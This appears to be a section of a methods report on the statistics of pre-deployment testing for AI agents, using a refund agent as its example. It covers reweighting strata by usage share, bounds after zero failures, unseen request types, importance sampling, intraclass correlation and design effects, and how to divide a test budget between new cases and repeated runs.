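Wiesbrock illustrates the effect of the weights with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another reverses the numbers and reports 86%. Both counted correctly, but the customer wants to use the program in Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs. The accuracy there is 90.7%, which either tester could have found by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their shares in Germany.

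The difference can be much larger when failure rates vary more between strata. In Tunctürk and colleagues' experiment, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B made no mistakes in 20 runs on chemicals with a single warning, but failed in 30 of 70 runs on chemicals with several. The experimenters chose a profile of 20% single-warning chemicals and 80% others, which gives an estimated failure rate of 34%. Reversing the shares gives 8.6%. These figures are rough because the runs covered only nine chemicals, but the fourfold difference comes entirely from the profile.

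Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, add up weighted rates over thousands of small cells and calculate an upper bound from the variance of the sum. That bound rests on the normal approximation, so after a clean record it is zero, however uncertain the profile is. The refund testers need to return to the reasoning behind the zero-failure bound. Their agent passes 270 routine runs and 30 disputed ones with probability

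(1 − p₁)^270 × (1 − p₂)^30,

where p₁ is the failure rate on routine requests and p₂ the rate on disputed claims. Among all pairs of rates for which this probability is at least 5%, they look for the pair with the highest overall rate, 0.8p₁ + 0.2p₂. That pair is p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 9.5%, and the bound is 0.2 × 9.5% = 1.9%, almost twice the nominal 0.99%.

In the worst case, all the failures are among disputed claims, because the test has the fewest runs there relative to real use. Each disputed run represents 0.67% of real use (20% divided by 30), while each routine run represents 0.30%. The testers could also calculate a separate 95% bound for each stratum and add the bounds, weighted by each stratum's share of real use, to get 2.8%. This is more cautious than necessary, because an agent with both failure rates at these bounds would pass all 300 runs only 0.25% of the time.

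The 1.9% figure is still calculated as if the runs were independent, although the 30 disputed runs are ten attempts at each of three claims. It is also accurate only if those three claims, which the testers wrote themselves, are typical of all disputed claims. Reweighting corrects the proportions between strata but not a poor choice of cases within a stratum. To correct that, the testers have to draw disputed claims at random from the log.

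When a stratum has few runs, HIP-LLM also uses results from related strata to estimate its failure rate. Tunctürk and colleagues build on this method. None of their three models failed on single-warning chemicals, in 18 to 20 runs each. Yet the highest estimates of the failure rate there were 7.6%, 11.5% and 13.7%, in the same order as the models' failures on the other chemicals. Those failures had raised the estimates, which seems reasonable. For the refund agent, however, 270 routine runs without a failure would lower the estimated failure rate on disputed claims. This relies on another linking assumption, which is risky for a safety claim because agents often handle easy requests well and hard ones badly.

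### How easy cases hide failures

Suppose the refund agent never fails on routine requests but makes an unauthorised payment on 5% of disputed claims. Disputed claims make up 20% of requests, so its failure rate in use is 1%. In a random sample of 300 requests from the log, about 60 would be disputed, and the agent would have a 4.6% chance of passing them all. If only 30 of the 300 were disputed, that chance would rise to 21%, because routine requests would have replaced half of the runs that could expose the problem.

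More testing does not help if the added cases are all easy. The table compares four ways to divide the runs between routine requests and disputed claims, assuming a clean record and independent runs. The last column gives the chance of catching the agent that fails on 5% of disputed claims.

| Routine runs | Disputed runs | Nominal bound | Reweighted bound | Chance of catching the flawed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
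| 270 | 30 | 0.99% | 1.90% | 79% |
| 970 | 30 | 0.30% | 1.90% | 79% |
| 240 | 60 | 0.99% | 0.99% | 95% |
| 150 | 150 | 0.99% | 1.58% | over 99.9% |

Adding 700 routine runs cuts the nominal bound by more than two thirds but doesn't change the reweighted bound. Moving 30 runs from routine requests to disputed claims nearly halves the reweighted bound without adding any runs. When the runs match the usage shares, as in the third row, reweighting has no effect and the ordinary formula applies.

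Easy cases can also accumulate by accident. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) tested language models on benchmark questions rewritten in different styles. Some questions had no acceptable rewrite, and whether a rewrite succeeded depended on the question's difficulty, so the remaining set could contain too many easy questions. To correct for this, the study grouped the original questions by difficulty, measured by the average score of all the models tested, and weighted each group by its share of the original benchmark. People testing a refund agent could face the same problem if their simulator often crashes on complicated orders and they keep only the cases that finish. Weighting can correct the imbalance only if some cases remain in every difficulty group, including the hardest.

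### Untested strata and uncertain shares

Suppose that 3% of requests concern purchases made with gift cards. The testers counted these requests as routine, but none of the 27 routine test cases includes one. The agent could fail on every gift-card request and still have passed every test, so the full 3% must be added to the bound on the failure rate, which rises from 1.9% to 4.9%. Further testing on other requests cannot bring the bound below 3%.

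Adding five clean, independent runs from the missing gift-card stratum brings the overall bound back to 1.9%, because an agent that failed on most gift-card requests would probably have failed at least one of the five. But these runs still allow a failure rate of up to 45% on gift-card requests alone, which would alarm a customer with a gift card. That rate has little effect on the overall bound because gift-card requests are such a small part of the total. If the retailer cares about each group of customers separately, it needs a tolerance and a bound for each.

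The usage shares may also be uncertain. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives a range for each share instead of a single figure. If a log of M requests contains m of a certain kind, the range for its share runs from

m / (M + s) to (m + s) / (M + s).

The number s can be read as a count of extra log entries whose kind is unknown. The lower end of the range is the share if none of them is of the kind in question, and the upper end is the share if all of them are. With s = 2, a log of 20 requests that includes four disputed claims gives a share between 18% and 27%. With 20 disputed claims in 100 requests, the range narrows to between 19.6% and 21.6%.

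That range is too narrow to serve as a confidence interval. It accounts for not knowing the shares before reading the log, but not for chance variation in which 100 requests the log contains. To include both the share of disputed claims and their failure rate, the testers can split their permitted 5% error equally between the two, which gives each bound 97.5% confidence. By the Clopper–Pearson method, the share could then be as high as 29%. The bound on the failure rate for disputed claims is 11.6%, and the overall bound is 29% of that, or 3.4%. Reading more of the log takes little effort and would narrow the range. A full month of 10,000 requests would fix the share to within about 0.8 percentage points. The main uncertainty would then be whether next month's requests will be similar.

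Tunctürk and colleagues did not need the formula in their experiment because they declared the 20/80 profile instead of estimating it from a log. To check how much the profile mattered, they let the share of single-warning chemicals vary from 5% to 35%. For a system that takes a majority vote among three models, this widened the range of the estimated failure rate from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty came from the test results, so testing more chemicals would have reduced it more than refining the profile.

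### Kinds of request that nobody has listed

The testers noticed the missing gift cards because they knew that such requests exist. Some kinds of request will not have occurred to them, but they can estimate how common these are with a method called Good–Turing estimation. Suppose they draw 300 requests at random from the log and sort them into detailed types, such as a duplicate charge or an item returned in the wrong box. If 24 types occur exactly once, the estimated chance that the next request will be of a new type is 24/300, or 8%.

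If we shuffle the 300 requests and turn them over one at a time, the last one is of a new type only if no other request shares its type. This is true of 24 of the 300, so the last request has a 24 in 300 chance of being a new type. The next request from the log has about the same chance. The argument requires a random sample of real requests, so it does not apply to cases that the testers wrote themselves.

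The 8% estimate has a wide margin of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the same method to study how often models encounter unfamiliar facts, restates a guarantee by the computer scientists McAllester and Ortiz. With 95% confidence, the error for N samples is at most 1/N + 2.42√(ln(80)/N). For 300 requests that is 30 percentage points, so the guarantee allows a true figure of up to 38%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 10,000 requests. The actual error will often be much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of types, but 8% still gives the refund testers only a rough indication.

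The result also depends on how finely testers sort requests into types. If they use only "routine" and "disputed", neither type occurs just once, so the estimated chance of seeing a new type is zero. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the method to types that appear in a sample fewer than a chosen number of times, and show that merging types can only make the share of such types look smaller. In one of their datasets, recordings from body-worn motion sensors, the number of types grew from 14 to 78 when they sorted by sensor angle and movement intensity as well as activity. Testers should therefore separate requests wherever a difference could plausibly change what the agent does.

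Pal and colleagues estimate that in a sample of 275 hospital admissions, about 95% of the probability belongs to diagnoses that appear fewer than five times. They calculated this from the observed shares, which assign zero probability to diagnoses absent from the sample, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. But rare types are not necessarily difficult, since a refund for an item returned in the wrong box may follow the same rules as any other. The 8% is what unlisted requests would add to the refund agent's bound if the agent failed on all of them, as with the untested gift cards. The testers can reduce it by writing cases for the 24 rare types and reading more of the log.

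Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, apply the same idea to kinds of failure instead of kinds of request. They estimate an upper bound on the chance that the next run will fail in a way nobody has yet seen. The method stays valid if testers check the bound after every run and stop when it is low enough. They tried it on records of real coding-agent sessions in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that a new kind of failure would occur in fewer than 10% of further sessions. The method is most useful when an agent fails often and in many ways. If an agent has never failed, any failure would be of a new kind, so the method only bounds the overall failure rate.

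### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

Testers often want to find as many failures as possible so that developers can fix them. Test cases that are good for this purpose can be poor for estimating a failure rate, and vice versa. Zhao compares finding failures to driving lessons, where an instructor makes the learner repeat the hardest manoeuvres, and estimating a failure rate to the driving test, which follows a fixed protocol meant to resemble normal driving.

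In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) measured how far the two aims conflict. They took published results for 12 to 101 agents on each of ten benchmarks and asked what testers would have learned from only a fifth of the tasks. They compared random selection with 13 other methods that choose tasks without running the agent. In one of these, a language model rates each task on several aspects of difficulty, and the testers take the tasks with the highest total ratings.

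On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the agent GPT 5.2 Codex fails 136 tasks, or 27.2%. The agent fails 53 of the 100 tasks that the language model rated hardest, compared with an average of 27.4 in a random 100. Selecting hard tasks therefore finds nearly twice as many failures, but using 53% as the overall failure rate would overstate it by almost 26 percentage points. Across the 13 agents on this benchmark, the median error was 25.8 points for the hardest tasks and 3.3 for a random selection. The hard tasks also cost more to run, about $80 compared with $45.

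Another method, category partition, sorts the tasks by features such as source and length, then takes one task from each category in turn. It had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks, including 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. On a set of programming contest problems, however, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. The method gives small categories the same weight as large ones and favors long tasks within each category, so the resulting average is not guaranteed to be correct. It also selects the same tasks every time, so it doesn't provide the random sampling needed to calculate a confidence bound, as random selection does.

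These results have two limits for someone testing a refund agent. Asgari and colleagues measured how well a selection of tasks reproduces the result on the full benchmark, which may not resemble real use. Failures were also common in their study, with the typical agent failing between 27% and 77% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark. A language model that can recognise a hard programming problem may be worse at guessing which refund request will trigger a failure that happens once in a thousand.

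Testers can pursue both aims with the same runs by sampling cases at random, giving hard cases a higher chance of selection, and then correcting for the imbalance. Zhao recommends this method, called importance sampling. Testers weight each result by P(x)/Q(x), the request's share of use divided by its share of the test. If the refund testers divide their runs equally between the two strata, as in the last row of the table, a failure on a disputed claim counts as 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and a failure on a routine request counts as 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Three failures on disputed claims and none on routine requests would give a raw failure rate of 1% but a weighted rate of 0.4%. The testers are almost certain to catch an agent that fails on 5% of disputed claims, but because they have fewer routine runs, a test with no failures gives a bound of 1.58% instead of 0.99%.

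To make the correction, testers must know both shares, and every request that can occur in use must have some chance of entering the test. Asgari and colleagues selected the hardest tasks, so the 400 easier ones had no chance of entering, and weighting cannot correct for their absence. Testers could instead draw tasks at random, with those rated harder more likely to be drawn. Zhao and Huang's 2021 paper cites such a method for image classifiers, by Guerriero and others, which gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate while exposing as many errors as possible.

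Li and colleagues also require an upper limit on the weights, because a single failure with a very large weight could otherwise dominate the result. They suggest guaranteeing this limit by drawing a fixed fraction of the cases directly from the intended use. If the refund testers draw half their cases at random from the log and choose the other half by any random method, no weight can exceed 2, and a clean record bounds the failure rate in use at twice the nominal figure.

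## Finding related test cases and measuring their correlation

Weighting routine requests and disputed claims by their shares of real use raised the refund agent's bound from 0.99% to 1.9%, but that calculation still treated all 300 runs as independent. The testers wrote only 30 cases, and some of those resemble one another. To estimate how many independent runs the 300 are equivalent to, the testers have to group the cases into families. Cases in a family share a template, source or environment, so they tend to pass or fail together, and the testers have to measure how strong that tendency is.

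### Why outcomes are correlated

The retailer wants a claim about all refund requests. For that claim, repeated runs of one case are dependent because they share the case's failure probability, which nobody knows in advance. If the agent fails on a case once, the case is probably one of the difficult ones, and another run of it is more likely to fail than a run of some other case. For a claim about those 30 cases alone, the runs are independent, because each starts in a fresh session and the agent carries nothing over.

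Testing a paraphrase is much like rerunning the original question. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about faults in industrial equipment, then changed the wording and the order of the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 58.7% of the original questions correctly, 59.9% of the altered ones, and 48.0% in both forms. If the outcomes were unrelated, it would have answered about 35% correctly in both forms. These figures imply a correlation of 0.53, and the same calculation gives 0.60 for GPT-5.4 and 0.69 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The values are rough because the same results list two smaller models as answering both forms correctly more often than one of the forms, which is impossible.

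Cases can also share a template, a document or a code repository, and how much this matters varies widely. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found that templates explained about three quarters of the variation in one model's success on a set of school maths problems, while repositories explained about 3% for a typical agent on SWE-bench Verified.

All 30 refund cases also run in the same simulated shop. If its payment system rejects everything above £500, no case in any family can end in a larger payment, so the whole test will miss any failure that depends on one.

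Some faults affect whatever is running at the time. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) list slow or unstable services, request limits and timeouts among the causes of varying results in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They gave each query 120 seconds and counted a timeout as a wrong answer, so an hour's outage would produce a string of failures on unrelated tasks. Testers should record the time, server and batch of every run. They should also spread the ten runs of each case over several batches, so that a temporary fault isn't mistaken for a problem with one case.

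### Sorting cases into families

The easiest evidence to collect is a record of where each case came from, which testers need to keep as they write the cases. For a refund case, it would list the author, the template or log entry, the customer account and the policy rule that the case tests. If a language model drafted the case, the record should include the model and the prompt. These records won't reveal similarities that arise by coincidence, as when two testers independently write about a parcel left with a neighbour. They can also list a case's immediate source but omit the earlier source it was based on. Qiu first divided the templates of a maths benchmark into a small pilot set and a larger set for checking the pilot's predictions, then noticed that templates of different difficulty came from the same original questions. Most of the questions behind the pilot set were also behind templates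 in the larger set. Cases that share an origin may also be only weakly correlated, as the SWE-bench repositories show.

Next, testers can search for near-duplicates by replacing names, dates and amounts with placeholders and looking for cases that share long runs of words. This finds copied templates but misses paraphrases, and it can group cases that differ by a single word that changes the answer. De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons in their questions, for example from "above" to "below" a given value, and added the option "None of the above", which became the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the old answer 63% of the time. A text search would put both versions in one family, but a model that recognises the wording and ignores the condition would pass the original and fail the reversed version.

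Searching for cases that require the same actions finds some related cases that a text search misses. Customers would write very different messages about a broken vase and a late birthday present, but if the agent should look up the order and pay £60 in both cases, they may test the same decision. This search can also group too many cases together. Most routine refunds consist of a lookup and a payment, so all 27 routine cases could end up in one family. The comparison is more useful if it also includes the fact that decides the outcome, such as the delivery date or the courier's log.

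Embeddings can find paraphrases at scale. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering program starts with each case in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until it reaches a chosen number of groups or a maximum distance. The result depends on that cut-off, and closeness in meaning is only a guess at whether two cases fail together. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, looked for clusters in 15 sets of benchmark prompts with a statistic that is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and near 1 for tight clusters, and got values between 0.61 and 0.90. But the statistic compares the prompts with points spread evenly through the space, which real sentences would hardly ever be, so these values alone are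 little evidence of whether the outcomes are related.

Finally, people should read the proposed families, starting with pairs close to the cut-off and every case that could end in a critical failure. They should do this before seeing any results, because a reviewer who knows that two cases failed has a reason to group them and count one problem instead of two. Human judgement is also imperfect. On one type of attack, Llewellyn and colleagues predicted outcomes better with clusters based on simple word counts than with human labels. Where a grouping remains doubtful, testers can calculate the result both ways and report the more cautious one.

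Suppose this search sorts the 30 refund cases into ten families of three. The 27 routine cases come from nine templates, and the three disputed claims form one family because they all depend on the same kind of entry in the courier's log.

### The design effect and effective sample size

Correlation between runs reduces the information in a test. If each run scores 1 when it fails and 0 when it passes, a single score has variance σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. The variance of the total score is the sum of these variances when runs are independent, plus twice the covariance of each pair when they are correlated.

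The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the correlation between two runs from the same group. Each such pair therefore has covariance ρσ². In a group of m runs, each run can pair with m − 1 others, which gives m(m − 1) pairs if we count both orders, as the formula for the variance of a sum requires. The variance of the group's number of failures is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With k independent groups of this size there are n = km runs in all. Adding the k variances and dividing by n² gives the variance of the overall failure fraction:

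(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the runs were independent, the variance of the mean would be σ²/n. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would be equally precise.

With the refund agent's ten runs per case and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 runs give as much information as about 55 independent ones. They would be equivalent to 158 independent runs at ρ = 0.1 and 33 at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 1, every case either always passes or always fails, so the 300 runs are equivalent to exactly 30. These figures apply to the precision of an average, and a bound on the failure rate when no run has failed needs a separate calculation.

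We can also read ρ as a share of variation. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* shows that if outcomes are independent once the group is known, ρ equals the variance of the group averages divided by the total variance. At ρ = 0.5, half the variation in outcomes comes from differences between cases and half from chance within them.

However many times the agent repeats a case, the runs are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, which is two when ρ = 0.5. The same limit applies to repeated verdicts from a model judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked models to judge each item ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Asking a judge again about the same refund conversation would add very little information.

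The figure of 55 still treats the 30 cases as unrelated to one another. In a family of three cases with ten runs each, a run shares its case with nine others and its family with another 20. If runs of different cases in one family have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect becomes

1 + 9 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.2 = 9.5,

and the effective size falls from 55 to about 32.

The design effect is larger when groups differ in size. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives it as 1 + [(CV² + 1)m − 1]ρ, where m is now the average group size and CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their average. If the testers had run some cases once and others dozens of times, so that the standard deviation equalled the average of ten, the design effect at ρ = 0.5 would have been 10.5 instead of 5.5.

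### Estimating the correlation from results

For yes-or-no outcomes, testers can use a formula by Fleiss and Cuzick, which *Large-scale survey of prion protein genetic variability in scrapie disease-free goats* applies to genes that cluster on farms. With k groups of equal size m, X failures in each group and an overall failure fraction f, it is

ρ = 1 − [Σ X(m − X)/m] / [k(m − 1)f(1 − f)].

The sum in the numerator grows when groups have mixed results. In the earlier example, the refund agent had six minor failures in 300 runs. If all six occurred on one case, ρ is 0.55. If four occurred on one case and two on another, ρ is 0.24, and if they occurred on six different cases, it is slightly below zero. With so few failures, moving one or two to a different case changes the estimate a lot.

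For critical failures, f is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. The testers therefore cannot estimate from their clean record how correlated critical failures would be.

The design effect above needs the ρ for proportions, but software can also report ρ on a different scale. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, a study of diabetes care in British general practices, calculated ρ both from the observed proportions and from a logistic model, which works on a transformed scale. The logistic values were much larger for clinical events.

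Mustahsan and colleagues measured ρ for repeated runs of the same question. They ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use. ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 depending on the model and difficulty level. On FRAMES, where the answer must be assembled from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 across models. A ρ of 0.5 for the refund agent's ordinary task success would therefore not be unusual.

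The correction is easy to overlook, and the same paper omits it from one of its formulas for the standard error, a measure of the likely error in an average. That formula divides by the total number of runs as if all were independent, while another correctly separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. GPT-4o succeeded in 6.6% of runs on GAIA's 26 hardest questions, with a ρ of 0.304. For that result, the first formula gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points and the second gives 2.7.

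A high ρ can come from differences in difficulty rather than from a shared source. Qiu grouped the problems of the benchmark MATH-500 by subject and difficulty and found a ρ of 0.40. Treating these groups as families predicted well how much scores would vary when each sample contained only some of the groups. But the variation came from the changing mix of easy and hard problems. Once Qiu fixed the mix, ordinary intervals that treat problems as independent contained the true score 99% of the time. The refund testers fix the numbers of routine requests and disputed claims in advance, so they should measure ρ within each kind. Otherwise the difference in difficulty between the two kinds would look like correlation within families.

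### Clustered standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought to language-model evaluation a method from the social sciences that doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ. It starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on the two questions, s̄ is the average over the whole test, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If two related questions both score above the average or both below it, their product is positive and the error grows. If the scores within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

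Miller applied this to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has the same maths problems in ten languages. The first four columns below are Miller's figures. The design effect is the square of the error ratio, and ρ is (design effect − 1)/(m − 1), the conversion in *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters*.

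| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Design effect | Implied ρ | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 | about 2,890 |

The conversion assumes groups of equal size. Where the number of questions per passage varies, the true ρ is lower than the value in the table. Even so, DROP and RACE-H differ so much that testers can't use another benchmark's ρ just because its format is similar.

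Miller also warns against counting repeated answers to one question as separate observations, as the refund testers did to arrive at 300. They could avoid this by averaging the ten runs of each case first, then calculating the error across cases.

For the refund agent's critical failures, though, the clustered and ordinary errors are both zero. Clustered errors also tend to be too small when there are few groups, according to statistical work that Qiu cites, and the refund test has only ten families.

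### DiagnosticIQ

De Silva and colleagues built their benchmark from 118 rules engineers had written for equipment such as chillers and boilers. Each rule links a set of sensor conditions to the repairs or inspections a technician should consider. A program combined the conditions and answer options in different ways to produce 5,180 questions of the main type, about 45 per rule.

The paper reports a ρ between 0.87 and 0.91 across 30 models. With 45 questions per rule, the design effect is about 40 and the effective sample size is between 127 and 133, not much more than the number of rules. For a model with 75% accuracy, the 95% margin widens from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points. The evidence for a difference between the top two models also weakens, with the p-value rising from 0.15 in a test that treats questions as independent to 0.51 in a test on rule averages. A separate ranking in the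 same paper shows Claude Opus 4.6 with a clear lead, but the ranking's error bars come from resampling questions, not rules.

The reported ρ is probably too high for calculating the design effect, which needs the correlation between two single questions from the same rule. If that correlation were 0.9, a model would get nearly every rule either entirely right or entirely wrong, but only 7.3% of model-rule pairs have an accuracy of exactly 0% or 100%. The accuracy per rule has a standard deviation of 0.222, and chance alone would produce about 0.07. The share of variance in per-rule accuracy not explained by chance is therefore (0.222² − 0.07²)/0.222² = 0.90, almost exactly the reported value. This share measures the reliability of an average over 45 questions. Based on the same figures, the correlation between two single questions is about 0.24 for a model with 75% accuracy.

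De Silva and colleagues' other intervals support the lower value. They are calculated directly from the rule averages and have a mean margin of ±4.1 points, 3.2 times the ordinary margin. This implies a design effect of about 10, roughly a quarter of the published one, and an effective sample size near 500. The score is therefore only about as precise as one from a tenth as many independent questions.

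### The embedding-cluster model

To use Miller's method, an evaluator must know which questions belong together. In an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Llewellyn and colleagues try to infer this from the prompts and the results. For each of a range of possible cluster counts, their model groups the prompts by their embeddings and assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate. It then gives more weight to the groupings that better explain the observed outcomes. The final score is an average over clusters, counting each cluster equally.

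They tested it on four sets of 36 to 64 attack prompts, with 25 attempts per prompt, against two small language models of 2.8 billion parameters each. Their model predicted held-out results with 4% to 73% less average error than methods that ignore clusters. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

Part of that reduction comes from the model's starting assumptions. For 64 prompts, these assumptions imply about 33 clusters before any outcomes are included, and almost always between 22 and 44, so a roughly twofold reduction is the default. Llewellyn and colleagues tried other starting assumptions and found similar results unless the assumptions were very restrictive.

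A bigger problem for the refund testers is that the model's intervals can be narrower than the ordinary ones. On one attack, the ordinary 95% interval for the success rate ran from 22% to 40%, and the model's ran from 24% to 28%. The model averages over the clusters in the test and doesn't allow for the different ones another test might have contained, so its interval applies only to the kinds of attack in the test. The experiment also used only attacks that sometimes worked. On a clean record, all clusters would have identical results, and the model would tend to merge them however different the requests were. The model is therefore more useful for proposing families than for calculating a bound.

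### Rare failures have their own correlation

The refund testers cannot estimate ρ for critical failures from a clean record, and the value for ordinary task success may be a poor substitute because the two can differ widely. If one run of a case fails, the probability that another run of the same case fails is p + ρ(1 − p). When critical failures are rare, p is close to zero and this probability is almost equal to ρ.

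That chance depends on the cause. If one agent misreads the refund policy and treats store credit as cash, it will probably make the same mistake every time the case comes up, so ρ will be close to 1. If another agent very occasionally types an extra zero, any case can fail, and a second failure is no more likely on the same case than on a different one, so ρ will be close to 0. Both agents could have the same overall failure rate and the same success rate on ordinary tasks.

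Measurements from other fields show that correlation can differ widely between outcomes, even within the same clusters. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* reports how strongly complications of pregnancy clustered within hospitals. Severe hypertension affected 18.3% of the women in the study and had an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.334 and a design effect of 289. In the same hospitals, uterine rupture affected 0.3% of the women and had a ρ of 0.005 and a design effect of 2.1.

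In AI tests, ρ also depends on how the outcome is defined. On the maths problems from shared templates, Qiu found a ρ of 0.74 for success on a single attempt and 0.28 for at least one success in 16 attempts. Khurdi's experiment gives a rough figure for damage by agents. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs, so if one run of that task was damaging, the chance that another was too was 4 in 31, or 13%. That is well below the 0.30 to 0.77 that Mustahsan and colleagues found for task success on GAIA, but it is based on a single task.

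A rare failure can still have a high ρ, as the misread policy shows. Testers may be able to estimate roughly how often a failure repeats from earlier versions of the refund agent, or from near misses such as attempted payments that the system blocked. Without such evidence, they have to consider the whole range of ρ. The 300 runs could then provide as much evidence as anywhere from 30 to 300 independent runs, or fewer than 30 if whole families fail together.

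### When removing duplicates distorts the test

Deleting near-duplicates can distort the estimated failure rate, because real customers often make similar requests. Suppose testers draw 300 requests at random from the retailer's log, and 90 of them are nearly identical reports of a parcel lost in the post. If the testers keep one and delete the other 89, lost parcels make up 0.5% of the remaining 211 requests instead of 30%. An agent that fails on 2% of lost-parcel requests and never on anything else has a failure rate of 0.6% in use, but its expected failure rate on the reduced set would be below 0.01%.

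The 90 similar requests are independent because the testers drew each one separately, and drawing one lost parcel did not make the next more likely. If the agent attempts each request once, the ordinary formula holds. It would not hold if a tester had written one lost-parcel case and produced 89 variations of it, because a single choice would have determined all 90. For this reason, Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends grouping questions by the unit of randomization, which is whatever the testers drew at random, such as a passage of text with several questions about it.

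Giving every family the same weight can distort the result, as deletion does. In Llewellyn and colleagues' experiment, weighting clusters equally lowered one attack's estimated success rate from 31% to 26%. In DiagnosticIQ, 58% of questions concern air-handling units. De Silva and colleagues kept this imbalance on purpose because these units are the most common equipment at most sites. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 77.4% when every question counts equally and 73.5% when every type of equipment does. A facility manager whose equipment is mostly air-handling units would learn more from the 77.4% figure.

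The refund testers should therefore keep repetitions that come from a random draw and remove or give less weight to those they created themselves. If 90 lost-parcel requests are too expensive to run, they can draw ten of the 90 at random and still give the group its full 30% weight. Running ten different requests is better than running one request ten times, because requests that look alike can still differ in a detail that changes what the agent does.

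## Dividing the budget between new cases and repeated runs

The refund testers spread their 300 runs over 30 cases. They would have learned more about refund requests in general from more cases with fewer repeats, but a new case costs more than a repeat. Someone has to set up a customer, an order and a message, and write a rule for judging the outcome, whereas rerunning an existing case requires only computing time. With a fixed budget, the testers have to decide how many families and cases to include and how often to run each one.

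### The variance at each level

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, divide an agent test into scenarios (a set of tools and a starting environment), task instances within each scenario, and single attempts at each instance. The refund test has a similar structure of families, cases and runs. Chance affects the measured failure rate at every level, because the testers could have picked other families, written other cases in the same families, or seen other outcomes on the same cases. With f families, c cases per family and r runs per case, the variance of the average is

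v₁/f + v₂/(f × c) + v₃/(f × c × r),

where v₁ is the variance between families, v₂ the variance between cases in the same family, and v₃ the variance between runs of the same case. Extra runs reduce only the v₃ term. Extra cases in the same families also reduce the v₂ term, but only extra families reduce all three.

Suppose, as before, that two runs of the same case have a correlation of 0.5 and two runs of different cases in one family have a correlation of 0.2. Differences between families then account for 20% of the variance of a single run, differences between cases within a family for 30%, and chance within a case for 50%. The table gives the effective sample size for several designs.

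| Families | Cases per family | Runs per case | Total runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 300 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 20 | 600 | 32.4 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 300 | 37.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 5 | 300 | 60 |
| 30 | 1 | 10 | 300 | 54.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 300 | 150 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 300 | 300 |

Doubling the number of runs on the existing cases adds less information than one more independent run would, but spreading the original 300 runs over twice as many families nearly doubles the effective sample size.

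### The limit on what repetition can add

Repeated runs of one case are worth at most 1/ρ independent runs, so K unrelated cases are worth at most K/ρ, however many times the agent attempts each. For 30 cases at ρ = 0.5, the limit is 60 independent runs. Ten runs per case are already worth about 55, so more runs could add only five or six. If the 30 cases form ten families of three, the limit drops to 33.

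Medical researchers face the same limit when they assign whole hospitals or practices, rather than individual patients, to a treatment. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, point out that a trial with a fixed number of clusters can't reliably detect differences below a certain size, however many people each cluster contains. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* gives the example of a trial with five clusters in each arm. If the intraclass correlation is above 0.079, no number of patients per cluster will give the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation.

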